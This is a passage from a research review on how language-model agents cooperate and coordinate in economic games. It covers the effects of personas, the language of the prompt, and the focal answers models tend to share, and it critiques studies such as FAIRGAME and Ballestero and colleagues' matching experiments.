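Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, that personas had less effect than other interventions. In versions of the dictator game, most models divided the money almost equally. Presenting the decision as a currency exchange made them keep more. So did using control vectors to alter the models' internal activity, a method similar to the one Ong and colleagues used. The effect of personas was weaker and less reliable in newer models.

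This is consistent with Ong and colleagues' results, since both teams found that changing a model's internal activity changes its choices. It is in tension with the large effects of prompted personas in the other experiments, but the designs differ in several ways that could explain this.

Cook and colleagues' personas described demographic or social characteristics. A person's age or background gives a model little guidance on how much money that person would give away, while a persona such as "You are selfish" is much more direct.

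In the dictator game, there is also no other player's choice for the model to predict. In a Prisoner's Dilemma or the climate game, a persona might change a model's predictions about the other players as well as its own preferences. In the dictator game, it can only change the model's preferences about the split. Goerg and colleagues likewise found framing effects in people in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the dictator game.

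The way researchers measure choices could matter too. A model dividing a sum of money can respond to a persona by moving a little of it, but when a model has only two options, even a weak persona effect may reverse its choice if it is close to indifferent. The experiments by Han, Ong and Leon and their colleagues also ran for 10 or 15 rounds, so an early difference had time to grow.

The designs differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Ye and colleagues found that the same persona can have very different effects depending on its layout.

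The names of the options may also matter. Options called "cooperate", "split" or "clean" make it fairly obvious which one suits a kind or public-spirited persona. In Han and colleagues' experiment the options were only A and B, and several models did the opposite of what their persona suggested. CSV and JSON are more like A and B. An auditor may be loosely associated with spreadsheets, and so with CSV, but words like "careful" and "cheerful" don't favour either format. A deployer who adds such words to a persona has little basis for predicting whether the model's choice will change, or in which direction.

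## Does the language of the prompt change the choice?

The supplier's agent reads its instructions in German and the retailer's agent in English. A faithful translation keeps the players, actions and payoffs the same, but it might still change an agent's choice. It replaces almost every word in the prompt, and much smaller edits have shifted models' choices.

Most of the evidence comes from *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), a program that runs games between language models from written templates, and from studies built on it. Buscemi and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. They wrote each template in English, machine-translated it and had a native speaker edit the result. Two copies of a model played ten rounds without exchanging messages. Each copy had a one-line persona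 describing it as cooperative or selfish.

### Five languages and two games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players received penalties, and most players defected most of the time. Penalties were generally lower in English, especially for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the players didn't know how many rounds there would be. Penalties were high in Chinese and Vietnamese, particularly for Mistral Large, and high and variable in French and Arabic.

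Buscemi and colleagues also scored each model's inconsistency across languages by averaging its results within each language and calculating the variance of those averages. Mistral Large was the least consistent, while Llama behaved much the same in every language. They rescaled the scores so that the highest possible value was 1, which makes it easy to rank the models but hard to tell how large the differences were.

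The Battle of the Sexes is a coordination game, so it is more relevant to the stock list. If both players chose Option A, one got 10 points and the other 7. If both chose Option B, the payoffs were reversed, and if their choices differed, neither scored. Pairs prompted in French did better than pairs prompted in the other languages with every model. Selfish personas lowered the scores sharply.

A match on either option earns the pair 17 points, so a high combined score shows that the players often matched, but not on which option. If pairs prompted in French usually chose A and pairs prompted in English usually chose B, both would score well, but a mixed pair would do badly.

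The scores also cover ten rounds. In the first round, with all languages pooled, Mistral Large, Llama and GPT-4o tended to choose opposite options, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to match. The French pairs may therefore have adjusted to each other faster, which wouldn't help agents that meet only once.

### A contradiction in the Arabic and Chinese prompts

The Arabic and Chinese prompts for the Prisoner's Dilemma list penalties but tell the player to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues document that these prompts come from the original FAIRGAME templates.

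If a model misreads the penalties as rewards, the researchers count its selfish choices as cooperation and its cooperative choices as defection. These errors can partly cancel out in an average over both personas, so the misreading won't necessarily make players prompted in Arabic and Chinese look consistently more or less cooperative.

This casts doubt on every comparison in this game between Arabic or Chinese and the other three languages, including the high penalties that Buscemi and colleagues found in Arabic and Chinese. It also affects the Prisoner's Dilemma inconsistency scores, which cover all five languages, since a model could get a poor score because of how it handled two contradictory prompts.

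This problem does not affect comparisons among English, French and Vietnamese. Comparisons within one language, such as between two payoff scales in Arabic, also remain valid because both prompts contain the same contradiction. They show how a model responds to that particular prompt, although the contradiction may matter more at some scales than at others. The Battle of the Sexes results are probably unaffected, since the payoffs in that game are rewards and an instruction to maximise them would be correct.

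### Cooperation by language in newer models

Han and colleagues knew about the mistake but kept the templates unchanged so that their payoff-scale experiment would match the published protocol. They treat the five languages as five different prompts rather than versions of the same prompt. The table shows how often each model cooperated at the original payoff scale, with each figure based on 40 games.

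| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese (contradictory prompt) | Arabic (contradictory prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 37% | 26% | 69% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 86% | 55% | 50% | 49% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74% | 78% | 81% | 70% | 83% |
| Qwen3 235B | 42% | 37% | 45% | 43% | 40% |
| Grok 4.20 | 88% | 80% | 99% | 54% | 84% |

Cooperation still differs among the three languages without the contradiction. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated less in Vietnamese than in English or French at all ten payoff scales, which is unlikely to be chance. But no language made every model more cooperative. Of these three languages, Vietnamese produced the least cooperation in Claude and GPT-5.4 Nano and the most in the other three models.

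The full data show the same pattern. Across all languages and scales, differences between models accounted for 45% of the variance in cooperation, while language alone accounted for only 1.5%. Another 17% arose because the same language affected different models differently. A deployer who knew only that another agent's prompt was in Vietnamese could hardly predict whether that agent would be more or less cooperative.

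Language also changed how strongly the models reacted to the payoff scale. Grok's cooperation rate varied by about 86 percentage points across the ten scales in English and by 54 in French. Four of the five models were most sensitive to scale in English, so English-only tests may overstate how much scale matters in other languages.

As a rough illustration, suppose GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation rate in each language were its chance of choosing one of two file formats. Two agents prompted in English would match 76% of the time. An English agent and a Vietnamese one would match 50% of the time, and so would two Vietnamese agents. Switching the English agent to Vietnamese would therefore not improve the match rate, even though both agents would then be prompted in the same language.

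### Strategies that change with the labelling

Cooperation rates don't show how players respond to each other. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, therefore sorted players into four types: always cooperating, always defecting, Tit-for-Tat, and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. They trained a classifier on simulated players and found it about 94% accurate on them, even when 5% of the moves were random errors. They applied it to games between language models and kept only the labels assigned with more than 90% confidence.

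Win-Stay-Lose-Shift was the most common strategy for Llama 3.1 405B, at 46.5%. GPT-4o was the least likely to be an unconditional defector, at 10.2%, compared with 19.7% for Mistral Large. Huynh and colleagues give the shares for each language only in charts, and they describe those charts inconsistently. According to the main text, Arabic produced the most unconditional defection, followed by Vietnamese, but according to the appendix, English produced the most defection and Vietnamese the most unconditional cooperation.

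The labelling method may explain the conflict. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit three of the four types equally well. The main analysis counts every type that fits, while the appendix seems to use only the classifier's first choice. If this difference can move Vietnamese from near one end of the ranking to the other, the ranking is weak evidence of how prompting in Vietnamese affects the models' choices.

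Another problem with the Arabic and Chinese results is that Huynh and colleagues probably reused game logs from the original FAIRGAME experiment, including those from the contradictory prompts. This analysis covers the same four models as that experiment, two of which they didn't use in their own games, and they describe their own language coverage as English and Vietnamese.

Their new games avoid this problem. One is a public goods game in which three players each decide whether to contribute 10 points. Under the cooperative persona, contribution rates in English and Vietnamese differed by up to 29 percentage points. The gap was largest for GPT-4o, which contributed more often in English, while Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both languages. Under the selfish persona, the models hardly ever contributed in either language.

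The 29-point gap is the clearest language difference in these follow-ups, but it comes from one translation and only 6 to 10 runs per setting for each model. Huynh and colleagues conclude that English substantially raised cooperation in every model, but their result for Mistral Large doesn't fit that conclusion.

### Do messages help?

Agents that can talk before choosing might overcome differences in their starting habits. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), using GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in Arabic, Vietnamese and English. In half the games, each player sent one message before every choice. They ran about 4,300 Prisoner's Dilemma games and 1,400 Battle of the Sexes games, half of them one-shot and half ten rounds long.

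In the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages lowered Llama's penalties in Arabic and lowered them more in most of the English games. In Vietnamese, messages raised its penalties, but its average penalty was still lower than in Arabic or English. GPT-4o did slightly worse with messages in all three languages.

In the Battle of the Sexes, Llama showed roughly the reverse pattern. Messages helped or made no difference in Vietnamese, but pairs often did slightly better without them in English and Arabic. GPT-4o went from almost always mismatching to moderate coordination over ten rounds without messages, but improved only a little with them. The confidence intervals are wide because Buscemi and colleagues ran only a third as many games as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

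The researchers also measured the length of the messages. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an unknown number of rounds, Llama's messages averaged 562 characters in Arabic, 651 in English and 723 in Vietnamese. GPT-4o's were shorter but followed the same order, at 418, 521 and 582 characters. The researchers sensibly attribute this order mainly to the languages themselves, since written Arabic usually leaves out short vowels.

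This experiment used the same software and penalties as the original one, but the paper doesn't say whether it reused the Arabic template, so its Arabic results for the Prisoner's Dilemma are in doubt. The English and Vietnamese templates are sound, but the direction of the difference between those two languages still depends on the model. Llama 4 Maverick's penalties were lower in Vietnamese than in English, whereas the original experiment found generally lower penalties in English.

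### Bargaining in Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati

In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) kept the rules of each game in English and added a line telling both players to "speak and bargain only in" Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati, so a mistranslated rule can't explain their results. They paired four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku) with one another in every order and ran each pairing 30 times per language in three games, for 4,320 games in total. Language-identification software classed about 90% to 98% of the messages as being in the requested language.

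In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide 100 units and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.

| Language | Offers accepted | Average first offer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1% | 43.3 |
| Hindi | 88.3% | 45.1 |
| Punjabi | 86.7% | 38.0 |
| Gujarati | 84.4% | 43.2 |

Acceptance was lower in Punjabi, Gujarati and Hindi than in English, but the drop for Hindi was not statistically significant. First offers in Punjabi were 5.4 units, or about 0.4 standard deviations, lower than in English.

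The English games had no added line about language, so that line might explain some of the differences between English and the other three languages. It can't explain the differences among those three, which all had it. First offers in Punjabi were 7.1 units lower than in Hindi and 5.2 lower than in Gujarati, and both differences were highly significant.

The other two games showed smaller or less important effects. When the players bargained over a sale, they took 3.4 rounds on average in Punjabi and 3.1 in English. The sellers' average gain differed by only about 1 point across the languages, which could be chance. By comparison, GPT-4o gained almost 20 points more than GPT-3.5 as a seller in English.

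When the players exchanged resources, they traded about 16 units in English and almost 19 in each of the other languages. Sinha and colleagues interpret this as richer exploration in a cooperative game. But the players' average payoffs added up to 60 in every language, so the extra trading didn't make the pairs better off.

These effects are all on bargaining, not matching. Both players in each game also used the same language, so any shift applied to both.

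### Culture or translation?

Huynh and colleagues favour a cultural explanation, which they call "Linguistic-Cultural Priming": a prompt in a given language might bring out the habits of the people who wrote the training text in that language. In their appendix, they link unconditional cooperation in Vietnamese to collectivist norms and defection in English to individualist ones. Their main text reports the opposite ranking of the two languages and suggests that cultural patterns in the training data may be responsible for that too, so neither ranking supports the explanation.

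In Han and colleagues' data, Vietnamese prompts did not move most models in the same direction. This counts against the simple explanation that models learn a general habit of cooperation from Vietnamese text. The text could still affect models' choices, but differently from model to model, because developers may use different Vietnamese texts or train their models differently afterwards.

Alternatively, models may be reacting to the particular words of a translation, as they would to any other change in the prompt. *BHASA* (2023), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages developed with native speakers, reports that some task keywords had no exact equivalent and that other words had several translations with different nuances. It warns that the choice of translation could affect a model's answer. The contradictory Arabic and Chinese prompts are an extreme example of translation changing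 a prompt, and native-speaker editors missed the contradictions.

A model may also misunderstand an accurate translation. Huynh and colleagues report that when the penalties were very small, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to maximise them in Vietnamese instead of minimising them. The Vietnamese template doesn't contain the mistaken goal, so the model seems to have misread correct instructions.

The bargaining results are harder to attribute to translation. Sinha and colleagues repeated the Ultimatum Game with two rewordings of the added line and with a version written in the target language. Punjabi still produced the lowest first offers, at 37 to 41 units, compared with 41 to 46 in the other languages. How often the proposer came out ahead in the Punjabi games was less stable, at 71% under one rewording and 52% to 57% under the other wordings.

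An instruction to bargain in Punjabi may also work as a persona, bringing up stereotypes of how Punjabi speakers bargain that a prompt simply written in Punjabi might not. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), a study of interpersonal advice in 12 languages, found that the two approaches affect a model's style differently. The bargaining experiment is therefore good evidence that naming a language changes behaviour, but weaker evidence about what happens when two deployers write in their own languages.

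Translation is the better-supported explanation for the FAIRGAME results, since there is a documented translation mistake and no consistent cultural pattern. Companies could reduce a translation effect by sharing a carefully checked text, but better translation wouldn't remove an effect of the language itself.

### What a clean test would need

The FAIRGAME studies used one translation of each game per language, so readers can't tell whether a difference between languages comes from the language or from the particular translation. A better test would use several independently written versions in each language, and the same number of paraphrases in English. Language has an effect of its own only if the averages for different languages differ by more than paraphrasing alone would cause.

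Those differences could easily be large. If paraphrases within one language had cooperation rates with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the gap between two languages with one translation each would have a standard deviation of about 21 points, even if language had no effect. A gap of 29 points would then be unremarkable. With five versions per language, the standard deviation would fall to about 9.5 points. The 15 points is an assumption, but in Ye and colleagues' experiments, changing an English persona's layout from prose to a list shifted two models' cooperation by more than 75 points.

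Native speakers should check each version against the payoff table. Before the model plays, the researchers should ask it which outcomes it would prefer, which would also catch a model that misreads a correct translation. They could vary the language of the rules and the language of the replies independently to separate the effect of writing in a language from the effect of being told to use it.

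Finally, the two players in a pair should get prompts in different languages. None of the experiments above did this, and no published matching game seems to have done it either. The FAIRGAME software could already do it, because it selects a template for each agent separately.

For a one-shot game without messages, researchers could use the choice frequencies in each language to calculate how often two agents prompted in different languages would match, without running those pairs. Buscemi and colleagues' message experiment included 60 one-shot Battle of the Sexes games without messages for each model in each language. The paper reports the players' combined rewards, which don't show which option they chose. If the logs record each player's choice, researchers could use them to estimate how often a model prompted in English would match the same model prompted in Vietnamese.

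## Do models still pick the same obvious answer under different personas?

Most of the experiments so far gave players two options named in the prompt. An open question such as "name a city" has thousands of possible answers, so two players choosing at random would almost never match. If language models often match anyway, they must favor some of the same answers, and open questions have produced the strongest evidence that they do.

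### Picking, matching and differing

In November 2025, Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models and 301 people in the United States twelve open questions. Players had to name, for example, a car manufacturer, a flower, a disease or a positive number. In the picking task, any valid answer would do. In the matching task, players won by giving the same answer as a partner, and in the differing task by giving a different one. Each model answered each question 50 times per task, with no memory of its earlier answers. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

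| Task | Two people | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differing (lower is better) | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Copies of a model agreed 58% of the time even when the prompt mentioned no partner, so most of their matching came from an existing tendency to give the same answer. The reward for matching raised their agreement by only 14 percentage points. It raised people's agreement by 17 points, more than doubling it.

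Some models hardly adapted their choices to the task. Gemma 3 27B agreed with its copies at least 92% of the time in all three tasks, even when agreeing meant losing. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with its copies less often when agreement was the goal (79%) than when it picked freely (89%). Thinking about a partner may have led it to consider several good answers, while the plain question had suggested only one.

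The models' shared tendency to pick the same obvious answers hurts them when the task is to differ, even though most could list close to 100 valid answers where that many existed. When the researchers had a model write such a list and then pick from it at random, copies of the same model agreed 12% of the time and different models agreed 4% of the time. Lowering the temperature made copies agree more often in all three tasks, which helps when the goal is to match and hurts when the goal is to differ.

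### Toyota, Paris and influenza

The 53% for different models is an average over questions that vary widely. Ballestero and colleagues list the five most common answers to each question, pooled across all the models, which lets us estimate how often two answers drawn from the pool would match.

| Question | Models' top answer | People's top answer | Two model answers match | Two people match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
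| Car manufacturer | Toyota, 98% | Ford, 47% | 96% | 30% |
| Flower | Rose, 94% | Rose, 84% | 88% | 71% |
| Positive number | 1, 79% | 2, 33% | 64% | 18% |
| Letter | E, 50% | A, 73% | 47% | 54% |
| City | Paris, 53% | New York, 50% | 37% | 31% |
| Disease | Influenza, 33% | Cancer, 51% | 20% | 29% |

Two agents running on different models could rely on their usual answers to match on a car manufacturer, but they would usually fail to match on a disease. People matched more often than the pooled models on letters and diseases. The models' answers on letters split almost evenly between E, the most common letter in English text, and A, the first in the alphabet.

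The city question also shows that players match less often when only one of them knows that matching matters. The models' most common city was Tokyo in the picking task and Paris in the matching task. Two pooled answers match about 36% of the time if both come from the picking task, about 37% if both come from the matching task, and only about 25% if one comes from each. So if the other agent's prompt doesn't mention the need to match, a deployer could do worse by mentioning it in their own system prompt.

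When the matching task asked for a month, people most often chose November, probably because they took part on 24 November. The models most often chose January. System prompts often state the date, which might lead models to choose the current month too, but Ballestero and colleagues didn't test this.

### Does it help to know who the partner is?

In the standard prompt for the matching task, Ballestero and colleagues told each model that its partner was another language model. In one variation, they said the partner was a person using an identical copy of the model, and in a second, they said it was simply another person.

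A second model classified the models' written reasoning and found that, when they mentioned the partner at all, they mostly described it as the prompt did. When they treated the partner as a copy of themselves, they more often looked for an answer that would be the obvious solution to a coordination problem, and less often for whatever would first occur to the partner. But matching rose by only 1.7 percentage points with a copy as the partner and 0.9 points with a person, and either change could be due to chance.

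The main experiment showed a similar gap. Strategic reasoning about what stands out was 68 points more common in the matching task than in the picking task, but agreement was only 14 points higher. A model that writes about its partner may be explaining an answer it would have given anyway.

### Fifty different personas

Ballestero and colleagues then assigned personas to 14 of the models. They based the personas on 50 of their human subjects, drawn at random, and described each one's age, gender, race or ethnicity, occupation and education. One persona was a 31-year-old white male teacher with a college education. The prompt told the model to answer as that person realistically would and to stay in character.

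Each model answered each question once per persona, so any two of its answers to the same question came from different personas. This makes the experiment unusually close to the stock list case.

The personas lowered agreement and brought the models closer to the human results. The main findings otherwise held, so the models presumably still matched better than people did. When the researchers paired different models, personas again made it harder to choose the same answer, and they didn't make it easier to choose different ones. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in charts.

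The result may overstate the harm that an ordinary business persona would do. Telling a model to base its answers on one person's background and experiences invites it to answer differently from other people. A prompt like "You are a careful auditor" gives it much less reason to name an unusual flower. However, these personas were all residents of one country, and deployers' personas could vary more.

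The experiment also can't show why agreement fell. Each persona may have consistently picked a different answer, or the personas may have made the model's answers less consistent in general. Giving both agents the same persona would restore agreement in the first case but not in the second. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to have each persona answer the same question many times and compare its self-play and cross-play scores.

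### Which questions have a shared answer?

Twelve questions are too few to show how common a dominant answer is. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and also to pick a word. Each model answered every prompt up to eight times, with no system prompt and no mention of a partner.

In 28 of the 96 prompts, a single answer made up at least 80% of replies. The models named oak as a tree and hammer as a tool 95% of the time, and the Sahara as a desert 99% of the time. For the median prompt, the top answer had a 58% share. The models agreed much less on a virtue (honesty, 23%), a reptile (27%) or a country (31%). When models didn't give the top answer, they often gave the same second choice. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments named other than ketchup.

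Some of these answers depend on the requested format. With an instruction to reply in one word, the most common painter was Picasso, at 59%. Without it, the most common was Vincent van Gogh. The instruction made almost no difference for trees, where oak had 94% of the answers with it and 95% without it. A deployer who asks for short answers could therefore stop models from matching on painters without affecting whether they match on trees.

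*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on 75 short prompts. On each prompt, a model earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. Based on their scores, two models matched on 43% of the prompts on average.

All five models answered "a number between 1 and 10" with 7, and "a minor lake" with "pond". Four of them chose Springfield as a minor town in the USA. They didn't all agree on an island, a moon or an AI model. For "an animal", Grok chose a llama, while the others were divided between dog and cat. The models gave five different answers to "a rich man", including "a poor man" and "nothing". One commenter thought the models hadn't understood the task. The author replied that the models' reasoning showed they had, and that they gave odd answers when no option was obvious.

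There are few common pets, but the models still split between dog and cat, so a small set of possible answers is evidently not enough to make them agree. A slight change in the question can also change the shared answer. The five models chose 7 when the range was 1 to 10, but most of the answers in Ballestero and colleagues' matching task were 1 when any positive number was allowed. The two experiments used different models, so the range may not explain all of the difference. But if one deployer's prompt stated a range and another's didn't, their agents could each confidently choose a different number.

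Another commenter objected that matches like these show a shared bias instead of real coordination. Ballestero and colleagues' picking task provides a baseline for checking this. Different models agreed 37% of the time without a reward and 53% with one, so a shared bias explains much of the matching but not all. A shared bias would work just as well for two deployers who only need their agents to match, as long as their system prompts didn't remove it.

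### Is the most common word the obvious answer?

Word frequency in the text the models learned from does not by itself explain these shared answers. Parikh checked how often each answer appears in large collections of text, and the models' favourite was the most frequent of the answers in only 14 of the 96 prompts. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", but carrot made up 92% of the vegetables chosen and potato under 1%. If the models had chosen words in proportion to their frequency, their favourites would have had an average share of 12% rather than 63%.

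Word counts are a crude measure, because people write about potatoes for many reasons besides giving an example of a vegetable. The pretraining text could still have taught models that a carrot is a typical vegetable. Parikh also compared versions of three groups of open models from several stages of training. The largest shift towards the usual answers came with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on examples of good replies. Some research that Parikh cites suggests that this stage may only strengthen preferences that pretraining created, but it still gives each developer a chance to change which answer the model gives most often.

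Models that developers or hobbyists had trained to have a distinctive persona gave more unusual answers. Parikh scored how surprising each model's answers were, given everyone else's, in bits, where each additional bit means an answer is half as likely. The six persona- and community-tuned models averaged 2.50 bits, compared with 1.54 for those from the leading US labs, so their typical answers were about half as likely to turn up elsewhere. Most of the unusual models moved back towards the common answers when the software always chose the most likely continuation, which suggests that their training had spread out their answers more than it had changed their first choice. It is unknown whether a persona in a system prompt works the same way.

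### Where people match better than models

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on questions where the obvious answer is harder to find. They took the questions from Bardsley and colleagues' experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, where about 50 participants in each city chose from short lists of options. The main analysis covered seven Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

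When told just to pick an answer, the seven models pooled together agreed more often than people did. When told to match, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. This may be partly because the model families chose different answers. When each family was scored separately on the Nottingham questions, the Llama models matched 2.50 times as often as chance and the Qwen models 2.14 times, compared with 2.18 for people. Aharon and colleagues write that people did better on these questions than even models from a single family, but their figure for Llama is higher than their figure for people.

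The gaps between people and models were largest on three of the Nottingham questions. One offered five times of the week, and most people who were trying to match chose Saturday night, while the models were split between two answers. Another offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida, but the models tended to take whichever option came first, and because the order varied, they chose different places. The third offered prizes. People chose money and matched 87% of the time, while the models most often chose chocolate and matched 54% of the time.

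Longer reasoning didn't clearly help. Aharon and colleagues ran the two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and more effort sometimes made matching worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. Reasoning can also lead models to choose an option for a feature that few other players would notice. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, while people guessing a partner's choice mostly chose 2000.

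An instruction to choose the option most unlike the others resolved some disagreements between models. On the list of places, they then almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and matched 57% of the time, about as often as people did. But the people had mostly chosen Florida, so models with this prompt would coordinate with one another and not with people, which a match rate for the models alone wouldn't show.

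### When both players come from Nottingham

The prompt that Aharon and colleagues call "culture" helped most. In effect, it gave both players the same persona. For the Nottingham matching task, it began, "You are from Nottingham and you have been paired with another human from Nottingham." It then instructed the model to choose what both players would like as people from that city. The Amsterdam version worked the same way. The table shows how many times more often than chance the players matched.

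| Models and questions | Plain prompt | Culture prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Amsterdam | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.85 |
| Qwen, Amsterdam | 1.92 | 2.80 | 1.85 |
| Llama, Nottingham | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.18 |
| Qwen, Nottingham | 2.14 | 2.31 | 2.18 |

When choosing a time of the week, models with this prompt almost always picked Saturday night and matched 95% of the time, but the prompt didn't help them choose Florida. With high reasoning effort, the larger GPT-oss model could also rely too heavily on its new identity. It often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year, and red from a list of colours because red is the club's colour.

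The culture prompt also brought the larger GPT-oss model's answers closer to people's. When Aharon and colleagues mixed the two sets of answers in the Nottingham matching task, the score fell by 0.87 with the plain prompt and by 0.49 with the culture prompt. In Amsterdam, it fell by 0.54 with the plain prompt and by 0.09 with the culture prompt.

This result is compatible with the finding that personas made matching harder, because the two studies assigned personas differently. Aharon and colleagues gave both players the same persona, which can lead them to the same answer, while Ballestero and colleagues gave them different personas, which can lead them to different answers. The culture prompt also named the partner's home city and suggested how to choose, so the persona may not explain the whole effect.

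Neither team paired a model that had a persona with one that had none, or a Nottingham agent with an Amsterdam agent. Such a pair would probably agree on Saturday night. But from the list of years, the Nottingham agent might choose 1978 because of the football, and the Amsterdam agent might choose 2000 because it is a round number.

### A greedy player at the bargaining table

In another experiment, Aharon and colleagues did change the prompt for only one player. In the Bargaining Table game, two players each have a square on a nine-by-nine board with several discs on it. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on a disc, the player they chose gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. The choices of the model's partner came from records of students who had played the game, so the model's prompt couldn't affect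 them.

The larger GPT-oss model earned 28.5 points on average with a plain prompt, 27.3 when told to maximise its own payoff and 29.1 when told to be cooperative. The student partner's average stayed between 31.5 and 32.9. With the smaller model, the partner earned only 18.8 points when the model had the plain prompt and 15.0 when it was told to maximise its own payoff.

The board suggests giving each disc to the nearest player. The larger model's results were close to those of a program that followed this rule. A strong cue in the task may therefore limit how much an attitude in the prompt can change a capable model's choices, although "selfish" and "cooperative" personas had large effects in Han and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, where the options were only A and B. Payoffs measure these choices only indirectly, however, because a greedy prompt could change which discs the players disagree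 about without changing the total payoff much.

### Does the shared answer survive a model update?

An agent may choose differently when its deployer moves to a newer model, even if its system prompt stays the same. In Affonso's study, cooperation also varied widely between generations of one company's models. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Coordination scores varied far less, with a standard deviation across OpenAI's eight models of only about 2% of the average.

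This is good news about the models' general ability to coordinate, but it is weak evidence of whether they kept the same conventions. The scores measure how often choices matched, not which option the players chose, so an old model and a new one with opposite habits could have identical scores. Most of the games lasted ten rounds or more, so a player could learn to follow its partner. The options were named with random letters. The nine most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, such as always choosing the same option. Affonso used no system prompts, and planned tests with personas and cover stories but didn't run them at scale.

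Aharon and colleagues provide a little direct evidence. Their Llama scores combine answers from versions 3, 3.1 and 3.3, so many of the scored pairs mix versions. The scores were well above chance, which suggests that some choices carried over between versions, but the researchers don't report scores for mixed pairs separately.

Parikh's census covers more model generations but offers no reward for matching. Later GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tended to give common answers more often than earlier ones. Claude models did too until the fifth generation, when some began giving less common answers again. After accounting for model size, Parikh found no overall trend.

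Two models of the same generation from one company can differ as well. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs, while the usual answers are cheddar and apple. It scored 1.76 on Parikh's scale of unusual answers, compared with 1.19 for Claude Sonnet 5. Two copies of Fable 5 would match each other on cheese and fruit, but neither would match a partner that gave the usual answers. The next version, Fable 5.1, scored 1.30, so it probably no longer makes some of Fable 5's unusual choices.

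## What happens when no option stands out, or when agents must choose differently?

Questions about cheeses and fruits have usual answers, but some choices have none. In other games, the players need to choose differently from each other, so picking the usual answer hurts them.

Hayler and colleagues' Cat and Dog game, in which Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 misread each other's light, has no usual answer. Alice sees a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. She can end the game for a payoff of 1, signal to Bob for free with the light, or pay 5 to remove the wall, which leaves the pair with a sure 5. If she signals, Bob can stop for 0.5 or guess the animal, for 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. The players share every payoff, so neither has a reason to mislead the other.

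### When is a free signal worth sending?

If Alice uses the light, the result depends on whether Bob reads it as she meant it. Call the chance of this m, and suppose Bob always guesses. Signalling is then worth

10m − 10(1 − m) = 20m − 10

on average. This is more than the safe 5 only if m is above 0.75.

A match probability of 0.75 is hard to reach. If each player reads "on" as "cat" with probability p and as "dog" otherwise, their match probability m is p² + (1 − p)², which reaches 0.75 only when p is about 85%. Two copies of a model that uses one code 80% of the time would match 68% of the time and earn 3.6 on average, less than they would get by removing the wall. If one player uses "on for cat" 90% of the time and the other only 30%, m is 0.34 and the pair loses 3.2 on average.

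Bob's option to stop adds a lower threshold. Once Alice has sent a signal, guessing beats the 0.5 Bob gets for stopping only if m is above 0.525. So if Bob has no idea which code Alice is using, he should stop.

### What the models did

The prompts described the cross-play test and included an instruction to aim for a high score in it, but pairs of different models still scored well below 5. When GPT-5.2 misread Gemini 3 Pro's light, it didn't consider stopping.

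Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same situation 100 times. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently switched the light on whether they saw a cat or a dog. Bob can't learn anything from a light that is always on, so his guesses are right half the time and the pair averages 0. As Bob, Qwen3-Max-Thinking read "on" as cat and "off" as dog, although it didn't use that code as Alice.

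Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played safe in both roles, removing the wall as Alice and stopping as Bob when they saw only a light. GPT-5.2 fell in between, removing the wall about 75% of the time. Paired with itself, it averaged 4.5 points and scored zero or less in 9% of games. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points and scored zero or less in 53%.

These models can build a shared code if they play more than one round. In a ten-round version with coloured levers instead of animals, always revealing the answer earns 50 points and perfect signalling earns 100. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 when paired with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. In the one-round game, the models had no shared code when they first met, and the agents exchanging the stock list are in the same position.

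### Red and blue lights, German, and a copy for a partner

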